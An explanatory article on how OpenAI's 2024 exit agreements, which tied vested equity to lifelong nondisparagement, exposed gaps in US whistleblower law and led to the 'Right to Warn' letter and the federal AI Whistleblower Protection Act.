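# How the 2024 OpenAI nondisclosure controversy led to federal AI whistleblower bills

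## Equity, exit contracts and whistleblower law before May 2024

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would forbid AI companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers or violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. A year earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes the bill as the culmination of that controversy, and says the controversy helped persuade employees, commentators and lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

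The contracts caused alarm because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, and because the law offered little protection to private-sector employees who reported a danger that broke no rule.

### Equity, vesting and tender offers

Startups usually pay people partly in equity, meaning shares or another claim on the company's value. For years OpenAI granted profit units, which Victor and Woo describe in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* as essentially rights to future profits.

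Employees earn an equity grant by staying at the company, a process called vesting. The standard schedule runs for four years with a one-year "cliff", as Walker explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). Nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest typically vests in instalments over the next three years. With a $1 million grant, someone who quits after eleven months leaves with none of it, while someone who quits after exactly a year leaves with $250,000. OpenAI dropped the cliff only in December 2025. Startup employees know they will forfeit unvested equity if they leave early, but they ordinarily expect to keep vested equity because it is pay for work they have already done.

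Employees who keep their equity in a private company may still be unable to turn it into cash. Private shares have no public market like the one where listed shares trade every trading day, and staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, warn that they are often hard to sell. Federal law also restricts the resale of shares that employees acquire through certain benefit plans. An engineer whose shares are worth a lot on paper can therefore struggle to raise a deposit on a house. She has to wait until the company goes public, is bought, or arranges a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy equity from staff at a set price within a set period.

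Tender offers used to be one-off events, often held before a stock market listing. Milanesi found in *The Rise of the Secondary Trading of Private Company Shares* (2019) that many private companies were by then running them repeatedly, as part of the pay package, to recruit and keep employees. The company decides who may sell, how much, at what price and to whom, according to *Liquidity Solutions*, a service description from Nasdaq Private Market, which runs such sales.

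OpenAI's share sales show how much money can depend on those decisions. A sale completed in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion. Staff had expected it in 2023, but it was delayed after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). In a later sale, the Japanese group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. About 400 current and former employees stood to gain, and Fortune (2024) reported that sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier. Another sale in August 2025 was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company, according to Fortune (2025).

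A former employee with vested equity therefore depended on the company both to leave her equity alone and to let her sell it in the next tender offer. If the company excluded her from tender offers, she could be unable to sell for years even though she kept all her units.

### Nondisclosure and nondisparagement

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids a person to reveal confidential information such as source code, training methods or customer lists. Most technology workers sign one when they are hired, and few people object to the idea. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the facts behind it are public. Suppose a company publishes its safety policy and a former employee thinks the policy is weak. If she has signed only an NDA, she can explain why in a newspaper article, as long as she uses only what the company has published. A nondisparagement clause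 would forbid the article even if everything in it were true.

Companies often put such clauses in an exit agreement, the release that a departing employee signs. In return, they usually offer severance pay that the employee has no right to otherwise. OpenAI instead put the employee's vested equity at stake.

Either sort of contract may lack an exception for reports to the government. Bullock and Arnold note that both are common in the technology industry and often so broad that they appear to forbid the reports that whistleblower law is meant to protect. A court might well refuse to enforce such a term against a genuine whistleblower, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out, and that risk can be enough to keep her quiet.

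There is a little direct evidence that confidentiality agreements can influence workers without anyone going to court. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quote an anonymous AI worker who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. The quotation comes from a survey whose full results had not yet appeared, so it doesn't show how common the belief was.

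### An engineer with a warning

Whistleblower law is mostly employment law. It forbids firing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for a protected disclosure, and each statute defines which reports count and who may receive them. In early 2024 the United States had no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. Congress had legislated industry by industry, often after something went wrong. A Congressional Research Service survey covered forty federal laws, eleven of them enacted after 1999, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower Laws, and More from CRS*. None was written for technology workers. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* advises them to look for protection in laws written for other purposes, which vary considerably. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation claim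 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical, slightly simplified here. In early 2024, an engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco is testing a new model. She finds that, with some effort to get around its safeguards, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. No rule forbids its release, and her managers intend to release it. She reports the test results in confidence to a federal agency, and the company fires her. The question is whether she has a legal case against the company.

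**Securities law** probably wouldn't protect her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities violations and several kinds of fraud to a supervisor or the government, and her employer isn't publicly traded. An engineer at Google, whose parent company is listed, would meet that condition but still wouldn't be protected, because releasing a dangerous model is not in itself fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report to the SEC or to the regulator of commodity futures, and they can receive a reward, but it too covers only financial misconduct. She might have a stronger case if the company had promised investors that it would hold back dangerous models, since she could then argue that it had misled them. Wilson and colleagues point out that employees of a company that had made no safety promises would therefore have nothing to report.

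Whistleblower laws for other dangerous industries do not cover the engineer, because she works in none of them. Aviation workers may raise air safety concerns with their employer or the federal government, and nuclear workers have their own statute. Railway workers may report "hazardous safety or security conditions", so Congress had already been willing to protect private employees who warned of a danger itself. Even if one of these laws covered the engineer, she might wait a long time for a remedy. The federal investigation alone took nearly four years in the retaliation case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, according to Wilson and colleagues.

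**The Whistleblower Protection Act** would not cover the engineer, although it is the law that fits her report best. It protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one broke a law. But it covers only federal employees, former employees and job applicants, mostly in the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) notes that a separate statute protects employees of federal contractors and grantees, and that it also covers disclosures of dangers to public health or safety. If the engineer's company sold its models to the government, she could try to use that statute, provided she had taken her report to one of the recipients it allows, such as a member of Congress.

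California law is the main protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but it is doubtful whether it covers warnings about dangers to the public that break no law. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021) bars private employers from adopting any policy that stops an employee from telling a government agency about conduct that she reasonably believes violates a statute, rule or regulation. An employee who is mistaken about the violation is still protected, but she must be able to point to a suspected one. The section also covers unsafe working conditions, as a staff notice at California State University, Dominguez Hills, explains, but only where the safety of employees is at stake, and a cyberattack on a power grid would mostly endanger other people.

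The engineer's lawyer could still argue that the company broke the law. Bullock and Arnold concede that an inventive prosecutor might fit the company's conduct under one of the broad federal criminal statutes, at least after a disaster. In their own version of the scenario, the company also lies publicly about its test results, which makes it easier to find something illegal. An engineer would want a stronger legal case than this before risking her career.

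The engineer's protection depends on the state where she works. Forty-four states let employees sue over dismissals that offend public policy, but Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, the same obstacle she faced in California. New York's statute also covers serious dangers to public health or safety, so her test results would have given her a much stronger claim there than in California. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) singles out New York as the exception among state laws that mostly protect reports of legal violations.

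### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The standard that would have helped her dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which first gave federal employees statutory protection against reprisals for whistleblowing. Congress strengthened the scheme with the Whistleblower Protection Act in 1989 and amended it again in 2012. According to a 1978 Senate report, the standard would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment.

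Courts have since turned the examples into a test. In the best-known version, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit listed three factors: how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing bear on whether the danger is specific, and severity on whether it is substantial. A harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The employee can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably hold the same belief.

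*Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011) shows how the test works in practice. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that her force was short of money and officers. The Interior Department dismissed her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first treated her remarks as a disagreement about budgets. The Federal Circuit sent the case back because a warning about danger must be analyzed separately, even when it is also a complaint about policy. Her claim succeeded because of one specific statement, that accidents were rising on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The board cancelled her dismissal in 2011, six and a half years after it took effect.

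If the AI engineer had been a federal employee, she would have had a good claim. Her report concerned one model and a test that others could repeat, and the harm could begin soon after release. Her case is therefore closer to the nuclear engineer's than to the environmental critic's. Her employer's best answer would be that the danger is speculative because nothing happens until an attacker chooses to use the model. A colleague who warned that AI systems might one day escape human control would have a much weaker claim, because courts give much less weight to harms in the distant future.

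### How a Senate bill moves

Only Congress could extend that standard to private AI employees across the country. In the Senate, a bill's sponsor introduces it, and other senators may sign on as cosponsors. Cosponsoring shows party leaders who supports the bill but doesn't bind anyone to vote for it. The Senate then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject. Grassley's went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). The committee's chair largely decides whether a bill gets a hearing or a vote, and most bills get neither.

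Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it, so supporters often arrange for a House companion, a matching bill in the House of Representatives. A bill lapses if it hasn't become law by the end of a two-year Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. Time for debate on the Senate floor is scarce, so backers of a small bill often try to attach it as an amendment to a large one that is almost certain to pass, often the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, tried this in June 2026 with an amendment that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the original bill.

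## OpenAI's exit agreements become public, May 2024

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on the risks of very powerful AI, left that same week. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had voted as a board member to remove Altman the previous November. He left with a friendly message. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On Friday he added that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald.

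Other safety staff had already left that year with little or no explanation. William Saunders, who quit the superalignment team in February, answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, the news site Vox published a possible reason for the silence. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, by Kelsey Piper (2024), described an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Leike had criticised the company within days of resigning, so the agreement evidently didn't silence everyone, but Piper did not report whether he had signed it.

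The threat was serious because equity made up so much of employees' pay. Business Insider had reported that OpenAI paid a flat salary of $300,000 plus about $500,000 a year in profit units. On those figures, more than 60 percent of an employee's pay was in units that she could lose when she left.

After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson wrote that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and apologised. On 22 May Vox ran a second article by Piper, based on hundreds of leaked pages, and published the most important documents with it.

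### What a departing employee signed

The threat to vested equity came from the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI's equity. Employees held their units through a related company, and the agreement applied the same rules to them. Departing employees had 60 days to deliver a general release of claims. If they missed the deadline, the company cancelled their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and they had to return any payments received on them since then.

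A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. The 60-day section contained nothing about criticism, but it required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI wrote one that went far beyond a promise not to sue.

OpenAI's (2024) exit papers open with a letter repeating the 60-day condition, followed by the release. Under the release's first paragraph, an employee who signs keeps the units she has already vested. She receives no severance pay.

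In return, paragraph 14 forbids her to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban also protects the company's officers, directors and equity holders. It has no end date and no exception for true statements. A former employee could argue that she wrote a careful technical critique to inform people, not to harm anyone, but she would be arguing this after OpenAI had already tried to take her equity. The same paragraph forbids her to "interfere" with the company's relationships with investors, suppliers and current or prospective employees, so OpenAI could have accused a critic of interference for talking a researcher out of taking a job there.

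Paragraph 10 requires a former employee to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she is liable if one of them repeats it. The wording covers only the agreement's terms and the settlement amount, so she could perhaps have admitted to signing something, although Piper described it as a ban on acknowledging the agreement at all. She could not have revealed that she had promised never to criticise OpenAI, which people would have needed to know to interpret her praise of the company or her silence about it.

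Another paragraph forbids her from using or disclosing "proprietary information", which OpenAI defined to include its policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". This definition could cover almost any informed account of how the company makes decisions.

Even after she signed, OpenAI could take back her equity if she broke these promises. It could also recover its legal costs and seek damages and a court order to stop her. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the losing side would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

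Departing employees also had little time to decide. The company agreement gave them 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself became void unless they signed it within seven. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Employees who missed the seven-day deadline still had most of the 60 days left, but to use them they would have needed OpenAI to reissue the release or accept one written by their own lawyer.

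As an exception, the release still let the employee file charges with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. The engineer in the earlier example could have left OpenAI, signed this version of the agreement and still reported her test results to a federal agency. But she would have given up any money from the agency's case, a waiver that whistleblowers raised with the SEC that July. She would also have given up whistleblowing claims, as far as the law allowed. If OpenAI had already punished her for speaking up inside the company, she might have lost her right to sue over it.

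Outside those exceptions, she could not take a critical account to a journalist, an academic or the public. The exceptions covered agencies but did not mention Congress.

### The power to block a sale

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units. According to Vox, the company warned him in new papers that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell his units.

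The company agreement let OpenAI's manager, OpenAI GP, LLC, set the terms of each tender offer and choose which holders could take part. Altman signed on the manager's behalf. A holder who was shut out needed the company's consent to sell her interest privately or transfer it in any other way.

Excluding former employees from tender offers had advantages for the company over cancelling their units. Cancelling a former employee's units is a definite act that she can challenge in court, and it may look like theft of her pay. To exclude her, the company only has to leave her off the list of sellers. She still owns the units, so the company can truthfully say that it has never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper made this last point about Altman's apology.

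Aestas, LLC had other powers over people who had left. It could buy a former employee's units at fair market value at any time, whether or not she wanted to sell. It could also cancel units entirely if it removed a holder on certain grounds, including "Cause" and the company's good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. The wording is narrower, though a company might well try to apply it to a prominent critic.

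### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team, where his tasks included forecasting AI progress. He came to believe that AI matching human abilities could arrive within a few years. In 2023, by his account, he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety"; Altman appeared to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

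Kokotajlo valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the equity had no public market. *OpenAI Exodus* reports that it made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. At the lower valuation, the rest of their net worth would be about $300,000.

The table shows his position under the contracts as OpenAI had written them, before it changed its policy in May.

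| Kokotajlo's choice | His vested units, worth about $1.7 million | Selling the units | Criticising OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | He keeps them, though the company may buy him out | Only in tender offers that the company lets him join | He may not, for life |
| Refuse to sign | The company cancels them after 60 days | Nothing to sell; if the company leaves him his units, it can still keep him out of tender offers | He may, if he reveals no confidential information |
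| Sign and later speak | OpenAI can recover them if it proves a breach | The company can keep him out of tender offers | He owes damages and possibly OpenAI's legal fees |

An employee who signed the agreement and then criticized OpenAI could be sued for damages, a risk that refusing to sign did not carry. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about the agreements, points out that this liability had no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost its author more than they owned. OpenAI would have had to prove both the breach and the damage. A very large award seems unlikely, but someone with a week to decide whether to sign could not rule one out.

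After his refusal, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. By his own account, he mainly wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, and he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

He kept his vested equity, as he confirmed in May. By then his refusal was public and OpenAI was under heavy criticism, so his case is weak evidence of what would have happened to someone who had refused quietly a year earlier.

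### What Altman and other executives knew

Altman wrote on 18 May, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that staff had been rewriting the exit papers for about a month.

Four days later Vox published the Aestas company agreement, dated 10 April 2023. Altman's signature appears on it three times, once for the manager and twice for groups of members the manager represented. He had therefore approved a contract under which departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a release. His signatures don't prove that he had read the term, which is about fifty pages into a dense legal document. He may also have meant that he didn't know staff were using it to threaten people. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI gave no direct answer.

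It is much harder to believe that no senior executive knew. Jason Kwon, then general counsel and by May 2024 chief strategy officer, signed the letter that made vested units depend on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. Yet Lightcap signed exit papers with such terms as late as 29 April, around or shortly after the time the team was supposedly correcting them.

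OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any vested equity. Piper reported no case that contradicts this, but she found that most former employees gave in to the pressure and signed, so OpenAI had no need to cancel their equity. If it was true that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, its representatives could have told departing staff so. Instead, they warned staff by email that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

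### The notice of 23 May

On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also released former staff from their nondisparagement obligations and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

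The release excluded former employees whose "nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise them. People senior enough to negotiate their own departures are more likely to have such agreements. Piper later wrote that Sutskever had one, and that the former OpenAI executives who lead its rival Anthropic probably did too. If she was right, the release left out some of the people whose opinions of OpenAI would have carried the most weight.

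Outsiders also had trouble checking who had received the notice, because anyone still under the old agreement could not say so. A few former employees publicly confirmed their release. Piper heard the same privately from others, including about half a dozen she had interviewed before the change, and concluded that the company had withdrawn the agreement widely. She had good reason to think so, because secretly holding some people to it after promising to release them would have gained OpenAI little and caused a second scandal.

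OpenAI's promise not to cancel units left a larger gap, because it did not guarantee that every holder could sell them in tender offers. Vox asked whether the company had used exclusion from these sales as a tactic or planned to, and a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it offered little to anyone who had refused to sign the exit agreement or wanted to criticise the company. Piper urged OpenAI to promise that it would exclude nobody for either reason, and it had not done so when her article appeared.

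OpenAI did include former employees in later sales, such as the one to SoftBank. But in May 2024, a critic with unsold units still had reason to be cautious, because the company agreement gave OpenAI the final decision and the notice did not change that. The company could also still force a buy-out. Some commentators doubted that the notice was legally binding, since OpenAI had issued it on its own and nobody had signed a new contract. However, a court might have held the company to a written promise that people had relied on.

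### Could OpenAI have enforced the agreement?

OpenAI withdrew the clauses before any court is known to have ruled on them. Some readers of Piper's first article thought the clauses would have failed in court. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post by a lawyer, argues that the agreement was "completely unenforceable". Contract law generally requires each side to give something in exchange, and it does not let one side surprise the other with new terms. When employees joined, the only warning they received was a line about signing a general release when they left. OpenAI later presented them with a lifelong ban on criticism and offered in return only what they had already earned. However, the lawyer had not seen the contracts or researched California law, which governs the release.

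OpenAI could have argued that the company agreement required employees to sign a release to keep their units, so it gave up a right to cancel the units when it let employees keep them. The case would then have depended on what a "general release" includes. An employee's lawyer would say that it means a promise not to sue and doesn't include a ban on criticism. OpenAI would point out that it was entitled to a release in a form it found acceptable. The employee's argument seems stronger, because if "acceptable to the Company" allowed OpenAI to add any demand it liked, employees could never have known what they would have to do to keep their pay.

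*Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum post by a reader who is not a lawyer, proposes by the same reasoning that a departing employee should have had her own lawyer write a plain general release and delivered that instead. She would have met the condition without agreeing to stay silent. OpenAI might still have rejected her release and cancelled her units, and she would then have had to sue to get them back.

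Labour law would have protected only some kinds of criticism. The release made an exception for rights that employees cannot waive under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who act together over their pay and conditions. That exception could cover a complaint about long hours, but it would be much harder to apply to a complaint that OpenAI had tested a model too hastily, unless the complaint also concerned the staff's own working conditions.

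Kokotajlo's figures show why even a clause that would probably fail in court can keep people quiet. If he had a 90 percent chance of beating OpenAI, refusing to sign would still have carried a one in ten chance of losing $1.7 million, an average loss of $170,000 before legal fees. He might have waited years for a decision, and even if he won back his units, the company could still have kept him out of the next tender offer. Signing would have cost him no money. An employee with no definite plan to criticise OpenAI would have had little reason to take that risk.

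Secrecy made the threat more effective. Those who signed had to keep the terms to themselves, so departing employees did not know that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, or that a colleague had refused to sign and kept hers. Each of them had to decide almost alone, usually within a week.

How much criticism the agreements prevented is uncertain. Many former employees had no wish to attack a company where their friends still worked, and some may never have noticed the clause. The best evidence of an effect is that the provision stayed out of the press from 2019 until May 2024, even though it applied to people leaving a company under intense public scrutiny. Saunders's case also suggests an effect. He would not explain his resignation in February, but by early June he was openly criticising OpenAI in the New York Times for releasing products first and fixing them afterwards. His release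 from the agreement may have freed him to speak, and he may also have found it easier once others were doing so, since he, Kokotajlo and other insiders published an open letter that week.

### Anthropic and ordinary practice

OpenAI's representative had described the company's conduct as "by the book". Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

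Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, acknowledged a milder version of the practice. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them in June. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, so a departing employee who refused to sign a severance agreement would have lost her severance pay but kept her vested shares. He conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them, and said Anthropic would allow disclosure and would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

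Equity can discourage criticism even without a contract that forbids it, because shareholders gain when the company's valuation rises. A researcher named Coxon made this point when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months and that Anthropic's stock takes six months to start vesting. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been prepared to forfeit equity he had already earned.

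## The right to warn letter, June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called on companies developing advanced AI to commit to four principles that would let staff speak about risks without losing their jobs or money, but they did not ask Congress for a law.

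### Signatories and organisers

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI. Five of them, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had left the company and gave their names. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of those still worked there. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation, according to the NZ Herald. Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there, also signed by name. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to do so. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the letter, he wrote that he had nothing to warn about at present and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

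Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised it, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group for free. He had offered Kokotajlo his help after the Vox story, and Kokotajlo passed his name on to others. About a week after the letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he represented 15 former OpenAI employees. In his view, California law treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot withhold them to make someone sign a nondisparagement agreement. His clients still worried that OpenAI might sue them if they spoke.

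### The argument

The signatories' reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders do not.
2. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.
3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
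4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves.
5. Ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, and no law yet regulates many of the risks that worry the signatories.
6. Employees therefore need a protected way to speak about risks even when nobody has broken the law.

Hilton gave the example of commercial pressure leaving OpenAI staff too little time to properly carry out the Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. Those staff would know that the company had broken its commitment, but the public would see only the published plan. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not usually a crime, so an employee who noticed might have nobody to tell except the company.

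The whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn disputed the legal part of the letter's argument. According to Whistleblower Network News, he thinks the public policy exceptions in California and most other states should protect an AI developer who has a valid concern about a catastrophic impact. The court rulings that Wilson and colleagues describe make this doubtful.

The letter's remedy is also in tension with its argument, because if companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, they also have reasons to break a promise to tolerate critics. In an essay on the letter, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders wrote that the principles were not laws but showed the direction the signatories wanted both laws and company policies to take. He thought employees and the public could tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them. That is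 plausible for contracts, which former employees can leak, as they did in May, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether managers were quietly punishing people who spoke up.

### What the companies would have to promise

**No nondisparagement over risks.** A company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and would also cover shutting a critic out of a tender offer, which OpenAI had still not ruled out. In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million, according to a CNBC report that Mowshowitz quotes. The principle would still let a company forbid criticism on other subjects, such as how it treats its staff.

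The letter called for a "verifiably" anonymous process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees would not have to trust the company to protect their identities. In Saunders's example of a good system, each report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator if the subject is relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member, who can identify the caller and suppress an embarrassing report.

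**A culture of open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. This would let them disclose much of what companies now treat as confidential. Saunders distinguishes facts that would help a competitor copy a system from facts that are merely private. For example, if managers said in meetings that they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could repeat this without revealing how the system works. Saunders also wants companies to encourage staff to publish candid accounts of their safety work.

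The letter asks companies not to retaliate against an employee who publishes confidential information about a risk after the proper process has failed, or if the company never set one up. The employee should reveal no more than necessary. Saunders gives the example of Eve, who works at a company that promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. If she reports a risk and hears nothing in that time, she may talk to a reporter, but she has no claim to protection if she skips the process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

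The engineer who found that her company's model could plan cyberattacks would need more than the freedom to criticise, because her test results are confidential. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She listed confidentiality agreements among the main pressures against criticism, along with the informal power of AI companies, which can make life harder for a critic's colleagues. If her experience is typical, removing nondisparagement clauses would change less than the other three commitments.

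### Objections

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that some whistleblower protection was necessary but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that releasing confidential information from a leading AI company could itself be dangerous, even with good intentions. He thought the signatories wanted safety staff to be free to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He would have limited the request to discussing risks without revealing confidential information.

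Achiam's version would not help the employee in Hilton's example, because the fact that her team had rushed its tests is itself confidential. The signatories had also accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process where one exists, but they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. They included protection for trade secrets in the principle on open criticism but not in the one on going public.

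Mowshowitz rejected Achiam's description of the letter but agreed that the last principle went too far. He doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and thought the threat of leaks would do a lot of harm. He suggested treating dismissal, loss of equity and lawsuits separately, with protection from lawsuits as the minimum. An employee who thought the danger serious enough would then speak out and accept that she might lose her job.

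Employees can also be wrong about the risks. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm, which would cover almost any AI product. Kokotajlo estimated a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone with that view could sincerely consider most new models grounds for a warning.

In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton complained that the group offered few specifics. Kokotajlo had told the New York Times that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft replied that the tests had used no OpenAI models, and readers could not tell who was right. Newton acknowledged that confidentiality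 agreements might explain why the accusations seemed thin. The best answer to the worry that employees may be mistaken is an independent organisation with technical staff, which could have examined such a claim before it reached a newspaper, but the signatories did not name one that could do this.

Achiam also worried about trust inside the company. He wrote that AI companies had let their staff talk freely about catastrophic risk on the one condition that they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that condition, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome objections raised in a meeting,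 but it is weaker evidence that her colleagues would invite someone who might later go to a reporter.

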